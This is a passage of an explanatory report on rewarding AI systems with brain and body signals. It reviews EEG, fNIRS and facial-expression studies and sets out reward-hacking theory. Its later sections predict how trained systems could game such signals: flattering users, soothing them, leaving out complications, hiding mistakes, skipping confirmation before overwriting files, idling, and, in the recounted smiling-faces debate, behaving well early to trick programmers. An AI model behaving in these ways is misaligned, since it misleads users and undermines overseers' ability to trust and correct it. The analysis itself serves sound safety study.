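The EEG recordings came from a public dataset by Ehrlich and Cheng (2019), for which 12 people watched a humanoid robot that sometimes did the wrong thing. No EEG was recorded while either arm was learning, and the 12 participants never saw the simulated arm, the can or the cereal box.

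The results therefore depend on how the researchers matched the old recordings to the robot arm's new movements. In the July study, they fed the decoder "time-aligned epochs" from the dataset, which are short segments of EEG aligned to events in the original experiment, through a buffer that imitated a live recording. In the November study, they "streamed sequentially" through the epochs. Kim's (2025) master's thesis on the July experiment, *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, describes the method as a way to "simulate streaming human feedback" and leaves live EEG to future work. None of the three explains how the software paired each epoch with a movement of the arm.

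The epochs may have played in order, whatever the arm did. The value of p would then be unrelated to the arm's behaviour, and on average the arm would receive the same ErrP reward for a careful reach as for hitting the lemon. It could not learn the difference from that signal, so any improvement would need another explanation. Random rewards can change how much a program explores, for instance, and with results this variable, some of the improvement could be luck.

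The other possibility is that the software chose an error epoch when a rule in the simulator classified the arm's movement as wrong, and a correct epoch otherwise. Suppose the decoder's average p is 0.7 for error epochs and 0.3 for correct ones. With a weight of 0.3, the arm would then lose 0.06 on average for a wrong movement and gain 0.06 for a right one. This would help it learn, and would explain why the ErrP reward approached the dense reward without matching it. But the researchers could have used the simulator's rule directly, and the EEG would only have added errors to it.

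On the second reading, the studies usefully show that a robot can learn from a reward that is wrong as often as a typical ErrP decoder is. Most of the 12 decoders in the July study were 70% to 90% accurate on a person whose data they had not trained on. On either reading, the studies do not show that anyone approved of the arm.

The July paper nevertheless describes the arm's behaviour as closer to what people want. The arm took less direct paths with the ErrP reward than with the dense reward, which the researchers attribute to users' implicit preference for keeping a safe distance from obstacles. The people in the dataset could not have expressed such a preference, because they were watching another robot do something else. The researchers measured how well the arm followed "human-aligned" paths by comparing its paths with an expert path they had defined themselves.

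The researchers also count it as a strength that arms learned well even from some of the weaker decoders. It is a strength if the EEG was responsible for the learning, but it could also mean that the EEG contributed little. An experiment with shuffled recordings or random values of p would help decide between these explanations, but neither study reports one.

### Blood flow and robot performance

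The fNIRS project at Tufts University, part of which supplied the earlier example of a decoder, doesn't have this problem because each recording comes with the actions that the wearer was watching or controlling. In June 2025, *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance*, by Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues, reported the project's first results, in which decoders told good, mediocre and very bad performance apart with a score of 72%. The team's fuller report that November gave 46% for the same three-way distinction.

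The fuller report also tested whether blood flow could predict, on a continuous scale, how far an agent's action was from a good one. When the decoders had trained on a person's data, their predictions accounted for about 80% of the variation. For new people, in the one setting where calibration helped appreciably, they accounted for 1% before calibration and 23% after. Differences between brains could cause this drop. But the decoders also trained on overlapping stretches of recording, so part of the 80% may reflect the same leakage between neighbouring segments that inflates workload results.

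Santaniello and colleagues scored each action by comparing it with what ten near-optimal programs would have done in the same position, so as not to penalise an agent for taking a different but equally good route. The method is careful, but like the simpler labels it involves no human judgement.

In 2026 the group used the recordings to train a robot. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* takes data from 21 people who watched or steered a simulated arm as it moved a black cube. A new arm then learned from these recorded movements, and the researchers tried three ways of including the decoder's verdict on each one:

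| What the decoder's output changed | Effect on learning |
|---|---|
| The reward for a movement | Little or none |
| How often the arm revisited a movement in training | Modest improvement |
| The arm's estimate of how much reward a movement leads to | Clear improvement |

Changing the reward, the closest equivalent of a reward model, hardly helped. Changing the estimate worked better, probably because it most directly affects what the arm does next. The brain data was useful only early in training and made no difference once the arm succeeded more than a fifth of the time.

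The researchers also ran a kind of control that the Korean studies lack. They deliberately corrupted the decoder's output, and the improvement shrank towards the level of an arm trained without that output. The output therefore carried real information about the movements, but it is less clear how much of that information came from the brain. The researchers trained their decoders on all the participants' data, and if this included the recordings that the decoders later scored, some of the output could be memorized labels.

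A more basic problem is that every movement already had a correct label. Software had chosen whether each movement people watched would be good or bad, with roughly equal numbers of each. The researchers could have given the new arm this label directly instead of a decoder's guess at it. Using the guess is a reasonable way to test the system, but the guesses are at best a less accurate version of the labels the software already had. The researchers acknowledge that the labels may not match the participants' true judgement, and recommend finding labels that reflect preferences more directly.

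### Predicting a driver's brain response

Recording a person's reaction to every movement a system makes in training would be very slow. In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) avoid this with an encoding model, a network that predicts the brain's response to an image and requires no more human participants once it is trained.

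Researchers recorded EEG from drivers in a virtual-reality simulator. They excluded 12 for motion sickness or lack of engagement, which left 20. Each drove close behind another car, which braked without warning every few seconds. The researchers measured the P3, a positive wave that peaks 300 to 500 milliseconds after a surprising or demanding event. The P3 was larger when people had to brake than when software worked the pedals.

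The network learned to predict from images of the road whether the P3 would be strong or weak, and it was right 82% of the time. The researchers had set the threshold so that half the cases counted as strong, so guessing would have scored 50%. They then trained a simulated car to avoid scenes for which the network predicted a strong P3. The car lost up to one point per step for such a scene and 100 points for a collision. Its reward also depended on its following distance and on whether it stood still.

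For comparison, the researchers trained another car by ordinary RLHF. Three people spent about ten hours comparing 2,000 pairs of short clips, and a reward model learned from their choices. The table gives average driving scores out of 100, which combine progress along the route with penalties for collisions:

| Training method | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| No human data | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
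| RLHF | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
| Predicted P3 | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

The predicted P3 clearly helped in the braking task. If the spreads are standard deviations over the five training runs, its 63-point lead over the car trained without human data has a standard error of about 16, and its 13-point lead over RLHF has a standard error of about 22. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that brain data works better than asking people.

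The two methods also use different kinds of human data. The three people in the RLHF condition watched cars that the researchers had trained and chose the driving they preferred. The 20 people in the simulator drove a car and reacted to another car's brakes. None of the 20 saw the car that learned from their brain waves or gave an opinion of how it drove.

Zhuang and colleagues use the P3 as a sign of mental effort or perceived difficulty, not disapproval, and penalise the car for getting into difficult situations. This is a good idea when the aim is to avoid crashes, because a driver who is working hard to stop in time is probably too close to the car in front. But a strong P3 can also occur when the car drives excellently. If a child runs into the road and the car stops smoothly, the passenger may have a very strong response and be grateful for how the car behaved.

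It is also uncertain how much the brain data added. The network's only input is the view of the road, so it may have learned to recognise a visible danger, such as a car that is very close. Time to collision measures the same danger more simply, and the simulator can calculate it exactly. The researchers already trained the car to predict it as a side task. Using it as the penalty in place of the predicted P3 would have shown whether the brain data added anything more, but none of the methods they compared does this.

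The reward model in the RLHF condition learned which of two pieces of driving someone preferred, while the encoding model learned how strongly drivers' brains respond to a view of the road. The encoding model gives a view the same penalty whatever the passenger wants, and Zhuang and colleagues say the current version works only for the situations it was trained on.

### Training on expressions

Systems that learn from faces are older than most of these. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* describes two of them. DQN-TAMER, from 2018, used emotional states such as "happy" and "sad" directly as positive and negative rewards. The EMPATHIC framework, from 2020, translated facial expressions and gestures into estimates of how the task was going, then trained the agent on those estimates. EMPATHIC doesn't have to assume that a smile is good, because its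 decoder can learn what each expression tends to accompany. But if the decoder learns this from events in the task, the task again defines what counts as good.

Santaniello and colleagues point out that some of these systems tell people to adjust their expressions so that the agent can learn from them. A deliberate frown avoids several of the problems with emotion recognition, because the person knows how the system will interpret it. But the frown is then a rating given with the face, and it loses the supposed advantage of being involuntary.

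Natasha Jaques and colleagues came closer to testing approval in 2018, because they used reactions to the system's own work and checked the result against people's ratings. They recorded the faces of people looking at sketches by a neural network, then trained the network to produce sketches that should evoke more positive expressions. In separate evaluations, people also rated the new sketches more highly. Sketches are a favourable case, however, because much of their purpose is to give pleasure, and the same test would be harder to pass with tax advice.

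Researchers who work with brain signals sometimes choose to use people's ratings instead. *MindPilot* (2026) describes a system that uses EEG to choose images that will steer a person's brain activity. To find images that would make people feel better, its developers replaced EEG with participants' ratings of each image, from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 over ten rounds.

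Hume AI has gone further than any other company in presenting expression as a training signal. Alan Cowen, one of Barrett's critics, founded the company, which develops voice assistants that respond to a speaker's tone. Hume calls its approach "reinforcement learning from human expression". It has said it trains its assistant on people's reactions, to optimise for positive expressions such as happiness and satisfaction.

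This describes the company's goal for the assistant and isn't evidence of what the training measures. To judge whether the reward reflects approval, an outsider would need to know whether the "satisfaction" labels came from the speakers or from other people listening to them, and how much weight expressions have relative to ordinary ratings. A caller who hears that a refund is on its way will probably sound pleased even if it isn't. The most useful evidence would therefore be a follow-up with users who had sounded satisfied, after they had found out whether the assistant was right.

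## Why optimisation makes measurement faults worse

Using a headset reading only to monitor a system does not change the system's behaviour. When the reading is used as a reward, training changes the behaviour to raise the reading, whether through better work or through a fault in the measure. A fault that hardly affects a validation study can then determine what the system learns.

### Defining reward hacking

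Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward without serving, or while harming, what the reward stands for. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this idea precise by comparing policies, which are complete rules for how a system acts. Let J_proxy(π) and J_true(π) be the average proxy reward and true reward that a policy π earns. The two rewards are hackable if some pair of policies, π and π′, satisfies

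J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the proxy reward but makes the outcome worse.

In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom equally but ignores the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. It becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic on half of all days then averages 0.5 on the proxy, while cleaning the kitchen every day scores 0, although the owner gets twice as much from the clean kitchen. Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies can include such randomness,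 a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

By that standard almost every proxy is hackable, including ratings. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a definition that is easier to meet. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before RLHF. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively (r > 0) with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a system trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. In one traffic simulation, higher average speed correlates with shorter journey times when people drive normally. But self-driving cars trained to raise average speed blocked the slip roads, which kept motorway traffic flowing freely while the cars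 queuing behind them never got on.

Overoptimisation means training so hard on a proxy that the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. People usually quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

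The regressional form comes from ordinary measurement error. The highest score tends to be high partly because of error. Of 100 answers, the one with the calmest EEG reading probably suited its reader, but its recording probably also happened to contain less noise than usual.

In the extremal form, the measure follows the goal over the usual range but not beyond it. A reader's workload may fall as explanations get clearer, but a blank page may produce the lowest workload. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), this error is harder to anticipate than regressional error because the relationship between the measure and the goal changes sharply.

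The causal form occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Customers smile more when they get good service, but an assistant that tells jokes can make them smile without serving them any better.

In the adversarial form, an agent's goals differ from those of the person relying on the measure. If a robot learns to take risks when the observer is looking away, the observer produces no ErrP.

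### Choosing the best of 100

The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which a system produces n outputs and the designer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose that a signal P and approval A both follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that they correlate at r. Then

A = r · P + √(1 − r²) · E

where E stands for everything that affects approval but not the signal. The highest of 100 values of P averages about 2.5. Because the choice ignores E, E still averages 0 for the chosen output, so its approval averages 2.5r. With r at 0.7, approval rises by 1.75 standard deviations. With r at 0.2, it rises by only 0.5.

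The designer sees the signal rise by 2.5 in both cases. Using a better sensor helps more than choosing from more outputs. At r = 0.2, choosing from 10,000 outputs instead of 100 raises the gain from 0.5 to about 0.77, while a sensor with r = 0.7 achieves a gain of 0.59 with only three outputs to choose from.

Real reward models behave similarly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons and used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They conclude that optimising a reward is much like using noisy comparisons to choose among random draws from a bell curve. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each further improvement needed far more data than the last.

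In this example, as long as r stays positive, approval always improves, however many outputs the designer chooses from. The improvement is smaller than the signal indicates.

### When a few errors are enormous

That reassuring result depends on the bell curves, which rarely produce extreme values, but EEG recordings often contain them because a loose electrode or a clenched jaw can shift the voltage far more than any brain response.

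Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analysed a proxy U that is the sum of the true value V and an error X. Suppose the designer accepts only outputs with U above a threshold and keeps raising the threshold. If X is independent of V and has light enough tails, and V has no upper limit, the average V of the accepted outputs grows without limit. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially. If X is heavy-tailed and V has much lighter tails, the average V eventually returns to what it was without selection, because extremely high scores then almost always result from extremely large errors.

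An invented example shows how the gain disappears. Let r be 0.7, and suppose that 1% of outputs coincide with an artefact that has nothing to do with approval. Each artefact raises the score above every genuine reading, and artefacts vary so much in size that the largest one always wins. The table gives the average gain in approval, in standard deviations:

| Outputs to choose from | No artefacts | 1% artefacts |
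|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 500 | 2.1 | 0.0 |

A set of 20 outputs usually contains no artefact, but a set of 500 almost always does, and the designer then ends up choosing an output at random.

The usual penalty for drifting away from the original model doesn't reliably prevent this. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while remaining almost identical to the original model, by very rarely producing an output with an extreme score. Capping the reward rules this out, and the ErrP reward 1 − p is already capped. The cap limits how much a single artefact can count, but an output that reliably causes artefacts could still receive the maximum reward.

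Kwa and colleagues tested two language reward models, and both seemed to have light tails. This is encouraging for ordinary RLHF but is little evidence about scalp voltages. They also warn that their favourable result requires the error to be independent of the true value, and they doubt that it is in practice.

### A new lever

Errors stop being independent when the system can cause them. Suppose that a system can put effort into the work, w, and into soothing the observer, m. Neither can be negative, and together they cannot exceed 1. The observer's body responds to both, but on reflection the observer objects to the soothing:

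signal = w + 2m

approval = w − m

Researchers validate the signal by recording people as they watch a range of systems, none of which was trained on the signal. These systems differ a lot in how much work they do (w) but hardly at all in how much they soothe (m). If w and m vary independently, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.01, the signal correlates with approval at 0.99.

A developer then trains a system on the signal. The system uses all its effort, because any effort raises the signal, so w = 1 − m. Substituting this into the two formulas gives

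signal = 1 + m

approval = 1 − 2m

Moving effort from work to soothing now raises the signal and lowers approval by twice as much. Training pushes m, the share of effort spent on soothing, to 1, where the signal is 2 and approval is −1. If the system put all its effort into work, both would be 1.

A validation study cannot reveal this if its observers are passive, meaning that their reactions have no effect on what the system does. Because m hardly varied, the recordings contain almost no information about how the signal responds to m. Adding observers would only make the researchers more certain of the 0.99. The recordings behind most physiological reward models have the same limitation. Neither the robot that Ehrlich and Cheng's participants watched nor the arm in the fNIRS recordings had been trained on anyone's brain signals.

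Manheim and Garrabrant call this pattern a cobra effect. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Before the reward, hardly anyone bred cobras, so the number of dead cobras was a fair measure of progress.

Whether training favours soothing depends on the coefficient 2 in the formula for the signal. If the signal were w + bm, training would favour soothing only when b was greater than 1, meaning that soothing raised the signal more than the same effort spent on work. Training is therefore more likely to favour soothing on difficult tasks, where a lot of work produces little visible progress and designers most need a good reward.

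Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, proved a general version of this result. A reward model can have a low average error on its test data and still produce a policy that does much worse than the best one available, which they call an error-regret mismatch. A low enough error rules this out, but the rarer the rarest behaviour in the data, the lower the error must be. If the recordings include almost no soothing, the error would have to be almost zero. The proof concerns the worst case, so it shows that a low test error doesn't guarantee a good policy, but not how often the policy turns out to be bad.

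### What happened to learned reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) published the first careful measurements of reward model overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every output would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and then optimised against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

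They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which expresses how far a system's outputs have moved from the original model's. The gain in gold score, R, followed two formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α determines how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how fast the benefit wears off. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, though the proxy score is still rising. The researchers fitted that formula to results for up to 1,000 outputs, and it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

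Larger reward models and more data reduced overoptimisation. Independent, normally distributed error cannot explain why the gold score fell, because with such error the gold score would have risen whenever the proxy score did, as in the best-of-100 example. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

Their experiment measures the gap between a reward model and the labels it learned from. They note a second gap, between the labels and what people want, which they could not study. A reward model trained on a bodily signal has both gaps, and the second is probably larger.

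The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that overoptimisation persists whether developers use RLHF, train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, or select among finished outputs. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it was worse when the reward model had noisier labels or less data, and that the true reward sometimes fell from the start. Most physiological datasets are both noisy and small, so reward models trained on them may have the same problem.

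Performance can fall quickly while the proxy reward rises. *Better Call Reward* (2026) follows a model being trained for legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions dropped from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, its answers were 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a larger set of 320 questions, training turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into right ones. The robot arm that succeeded less often when its ErrP reward had too much weight may be a physiological example of the same problem, but those results varied too much to tell.

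Keeping a system close to its starting point can help. Laidlaw and colleagues trained systems on faulty proxies in five environments, and without a penalty for drift, all five ended up below the base policy. For a language model, the true reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2. With the best penalty it rose to 16.9, and the best penalty also improved on the base policy in the other four environments. In their theory, the penalty should be proportional to √(1 − r²), which is 0.71 for a proxy with r at 0.7 and 0.98 for one with r at 0.2, so a weaker proxy needs a stronger penalty. However, they identified the best penalties by looking at the true reward, which a designer who has only a headset can't see.

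### From a fault in the measure to a failure in the system

A faulty proxy doesn't always do harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is always too high by the same amount. It still ranks every output correctly, so optimising it is safe. The harm depends on how the errors relate to the behaviour that training can produce. The faults that psychologists look for in a test therefore lead to different failures:

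| Fault in the measure | Result of training on it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It omits part of approval | The system neglects that part | Damage that nobody notices causes no reaction, so the system takes no care to avoid it |
| It responds to an irrelevant cause | The system exploits the cause | A warm tone calms the reader, so every answer has one |
| It generalises poorly | The measure fails on new behaviour | A decoder that learned from slow robot movements misjudges fast ones |
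| It drifts | The system keeps old habits | Observers have come to like a new route, but the reward model still penalises it |

Optimisation can lead to severe neglect of whatever a measure omits, because effort spent there could have gone towards raising the score. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that, under certain assumptions, optimising a proxy that omits some of what matters can make the true reward arbitrarily low. Laidlaw and colleagues used several environments, including a pandemic simulation whose proxy leaves out the political damage caused by restrictions. Optimising this proxy without restraint lowered the true reward from about −12 to −30.

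Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, measured how language models exploit an irrelevant cause of high reward, in this case formatting. Their models scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher on the proxy reward than on a stronger gold reward. An average answer contained about 16 headings or bold phrases and 15 list markers, and deleting only this formatting lowered the proxy score by 0.485 standard deviations. The researchers also edited the reward model in controlled ways and continued training. The edits that produced the smallest gaps between proxy and gold over the first 30 steps tended to produce the largest by step 200, so a short trial can favour the wrong reward. Real upgrades to the reward model, however, kept their order.

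Lukas Fluri's summary, *the perils of optimizing learned reward functions*, illustrates failure on new behaviour with a chatbot whose reward model has learned to penalise harmful answers. The training data contain almost no harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space, so the reward model could score such answers highly with almost no effect on its average error. The chatbot could then learn to write them. A decoder could fail in the same way on any behaviour that nobody wearing a headset has yet seen.

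In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested the obvious remedy for drift, which is to collect new data and retrain. They ran this cycle four times, with a gold model supplying the labels. Overoptimisation decreased but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains tailed off after three rounds.

Retraining works for ratings because a rater who notices a trick can give it a lower rating. With a bodily signal, new recordings correct only the reward model's predictions of that signal. In the soothing example, the recordings would confirm that soothing raises the signal, so the retrained reward model would reward soothing with greater confidence.

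### Does noise only slow learning down?

A defender of bodily signals can reply that every reward is noisy and that training averages the noise out. There is good evidence for this. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed training on a reward of 1 or 0 that is sometimes wrong. In their model, the outcome depends on

J = TPR − FPR

where TPR is the share of good outputs that receive the reward and FPR is the share of bad outputs that do. If J is above 0, good outputs take over, and noise affects only how long that takes. If J is 0, nothing improves, and if it is below 0, bad outputs take over. When Rad and colleagues deliberately corrupted the reward of a code-writing model, its accuracy rose or fell as the formula predicts.

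ErrP decoders can easily meet this condition. If a move earned a reward whenever Xu and colleagues' decoder detected no ErrP, 70% of correct moves and 27% of wrong ones would earn it, so J would be 0.43.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports how much such errors lowered scores in training on programming problems, mostly from single runs. The score on unit tests peaked at 0.892 with both error rates at 5%, and at 0.869 with both at 30%. A run with both rates at 50%, which makes the reward random, still reached 0.781, so raising the rates from 5% to 30% removed about a fifth of the gain over random reward. Aouad and colleagues also found that their square-root trend held when noise reversed 33.6% of the comparisons.

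In all of these experiments, the wrong judgements were chosen at random, so the system could not make errors in its favour more likely. Some errors in bodily signals are also random, such as electrical interference from a nearby lift, which will slow a system's learning without teaching it anything. But a system can influence how startled, amused or calm its observer is, and J can then change during training, as Rad and colleagues acknowledge.

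Suppose a decoder passes 80% of good answers and 20% of ordinary bad ones, but 90% of bad answers that soothe the reader. At first, half of the answers are good, and one bad answer in a hundred is soothing. J is 0.59, so the decoder looks sound. In each round of training, each kind of answer becomes more or less common in proportion to how often it passes. After five rounds, 98% of the answers are good, and a developer might well stop checking. But soothing answers pass slightly more often than good ones, so their share keeps growing. They make up more than half of all answers after 40 rounds and 99% after 80. By then J has fallen to −0.1, because nearly every remaining bad answer is a soothing one.

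## What reward hacking against a bodily signal would look like

Researchers were arguing about AI that games human smiles long before anyone trained a robot on ErrPs. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into far more intelligent ones, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative when they were unhappy. A developer today would build a reward model on emotion recognition in much the same way, though not for a superintelligent machine.

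Hibbard himself warned that rewarding a machine for average human happiness might reinforce behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. He suggested a mother's love as a better model, because a mother values each child and puts her energy where it is needed.

### Tiny smiling faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thought the plan would fail in a stranger way. The machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces, because its recogniser might count them as smiles. In *Magical Categories*, he explains why training wouldn't rule this out. Suppose the training pictures show smiles as positive examples, and frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. "Anything shaped like a smile" and "a smile on a living person" sort these pictures the same way. The two categories give different results only for something new, such as a smile-shaped molecule,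 and the training pictures don't show which category the programmers meant.

Yudkowsky adds that even a perfect smile recogniser would not be enough. The machine would appear to work while it was too weak to get smiles except by pleasing its programmers. Once it was strong enough, it would force their faces into permanent smiles. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar example in 2014. According to a summary by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, an AI with the goal of making people smile could paralyse their facial muscles in a beaming expression.

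Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because they require a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny picture from a human face. Hibbard (2003) had already argued on a mailing list that an intelligent mind would build a model of the world in which happiness goes with family life, freedom and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He wrote that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

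The charge of contradiction does not account for the difference between what the machine knows and what it is rewarded for. In Hibbard's plan, engineers train the recogniser first and then hard-wire it. The machine could later learn far more about faces than the recogniser did and still be reinforced by the recogniser's mistakes. Similarly, a student graded on word count may knowingly write padding. Hibbard's reply is stronger if recognisers become more accurate than people, as he expected. But a recogniser that could distinguish a paralysed smile from a happy one might still accept happiness caused by a drug. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought a drug in the water supply would have been a much better example than the smiling faces.

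In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) still rejected the smiling-faces story but admitted that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy.

### What needs a superintelligence and what doesn't

A system can learn to hack a bodily signal if its reward depends on the signal, some available behaviour raises the signal more easily than good work does, and the system tries that behaviour often enough during training for it to be reinforced. It doesn't need the power to fill a galaxy with molecules, which no AI system has, or the physical control over people's bodies needed to paralyse everyone's face. Nor does it need a plan or any knowledge that a headset exists. A language model varies its wording from one answer to the next, and if the soothing versions receive more reward, it will produce more of them.

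Yudkowsky's point about a machine that behaves well while it is weak also applies in more ordinary cases. An assistant that can only fill in a tax form has few ways to please anyone except by filling it in correctly. If its developer adds a voice, a memory of past conversations and the freedom to choose topics, it gains many ways to please people without filling in the form any better. A signal that worked well for the first assistant may fail for the second, even if the second is no more intelligent.

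Another commenter on *Magical Categories* argued that the smiles of a few programmers would be trivial next to the number the machine could manufacture later, so its main reason to behave well early on would be to trick the programmers. This argument is more demanding because it requires a system that plans ahead and understands its own situation.

The possible hacks differ in what the system changes, which also affects how capable it has to be:

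| What the system changes | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The work | Leaving out a complication | Some choice over what to write or do |
| The stimulus | Adding praise to an unchanged answer | Some choice over presentation |
| The person | Getting a user used to poor service | Repeated contact and a reward that covers a long period |
| The decoder or sensor | Causing a signal that the decoder misreads | A weakness in the decoder, or access to the equipment |

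Most of these behaviours are predictions, although researchers have observed some close relatives.

### Changing the work

Suppose an assistant earns more reward when EEG shows a lower workload. Training would favour shorter answers, simpler words and fewer options. People often want these things, so the early results might be a real improvement.

Reward hacking would start with the assistant leaving out complications. In an invented example, a self-employed person asks whether they can deduct a home office from their tax. An exception applies to one user in ten, and reading about it takes every user 3 units of effort. If the assistant leaves it out, that one user spends 40 units sorting out the problem six months later, which averages 0.1 × 40 = 4 units per user. Including the exception therefore saves effort over the whole year. But the headset records only the conversation, during which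 leaving the exception out saves 3 units every time, so training would teach the assistant to withhold it.

The EEG marker would encourage bland text. Alpha power falls with workload but rises when the mind wanders, so a decoder that treats high alpha as low workload would reward text that lets the reader's mind wander. Effort also drops when people decide a task is hopeless, so an explanation so dense that the reader gives up could score as well as a clear one.

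For an agent that acts on a user's behalf, the same reward would discourage questions. If the agent asks before overwriting a file, the user has to stop, remember what the file contains and decide, whereas overwriting it without asking takes no effort from the user. Workload would fall as the agent asked less, and it could stop asking about important decisions too.

A reward based on ErrPs would favour behaviour that observers can predict, even when a surprising action would be better. It could also favour doing nothing. Xu and colleagues' decoder raised false alarms on about 30% of correct moves. Suppose each alarm subtracts 1 point from a robot's score and a job takes 20 movements. A robot that performs every movement perfectly would lose 6 points on average. If the decoder only checks the EEG after a movement, a robot that never moves loses nothing. Training would therefore favour standing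 still unless finishing the job earned more than 6 points.

Rewarding a robot with 1 − p for each movement, where p is the decoder's estimated probability of an error-related potential (ErrP), would encourage unnecessary movements because the reward is never negative. If p averages 0.3, the robot receives an average of 0.7 points per movement, so 50 unnecessary movements that don't raise p would add 35 points. The robot would learn to prolong the task unless the designer limited its time or added a large enough reward for finishing.

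The closest example is the overly cautious robot arm from Korea University, though its results varied too much to show that the ErrP reward caused its caution. Observers can also object to inactivity, as they did when the program in Xu and colleagues' maze game wrongly stayed in place.

Gradual errors are harder to catch. Suppose that the quality of a robot's work falls from 1 to 0.2 in 40 steps of 0.02, and that an observer's expectation shifts by half of each prediction error, the median rate in Stewardson and Sambrook's study. The prediction error then settles at

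−0.02 / 0.5 = −0.04

If the quality fell by the same amount all at once, the first prediction error would be −0.8, 20 times as large as in the gradual decline. By the time the observer has fully adjusted, the errors add up to −1.6 in both cases, so a penalty based on their exact sum would be the same for both. But an ErrP decoder needs a distinct event, so it would probably miss dozens of small errors. A system trained on its output would then be penalised less for lowering quality gradually.

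An ErrP-based reward would not penalize errors that the person doesn't see. A system could learn this without tracking anyone's gaze. If mistakes in the third appendix of a report cause fewer ErrPs than mistakes in the opening paragraph, training will do less to reduce mistakes in the appendix. Training could also teach an agent not to disclose a hidden mistake, since admitting it may provoke an ErrP.

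### Changing the stimulus

A system can also raise its reward by changing what accompanies its work rather than the work itself. If the reward comes from emotion recognition, we should expect flattery. Praising a business plan is quicker than finding the flaw in its cash flow, and less likely to make the owner frown. Jokes would also raise the reward. If the household robot's owner laughs every time it puts the cat's dinner in the dishwasher, a reward based on smile detection would reinforce that behavior.

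The form of reward hacking would depend on the signal. An assistant rewarded for reducing users' mental workload might drop praise, because praise makes answers longer. A decoder of error-related potentials (ErrPs) could penalise jokes, because they usually rely on surprise. A developer who switched sensors because an assistant had begun to flatter users might end up with a dull assistant instead.

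Brain researchers have already optimised words and pictures for the brain responses they produce, though not to train an assistant. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) recorded five people with fMRI as they read 1,000 six-word sentences. They trained an encoding model to predict how strongly each sentence activated the language network, a set of regions on the left side of the brain. They then used the model to rank about 1.8 million sentences and selected the 250 with the highest predicted responses and the 250 with the lowest.

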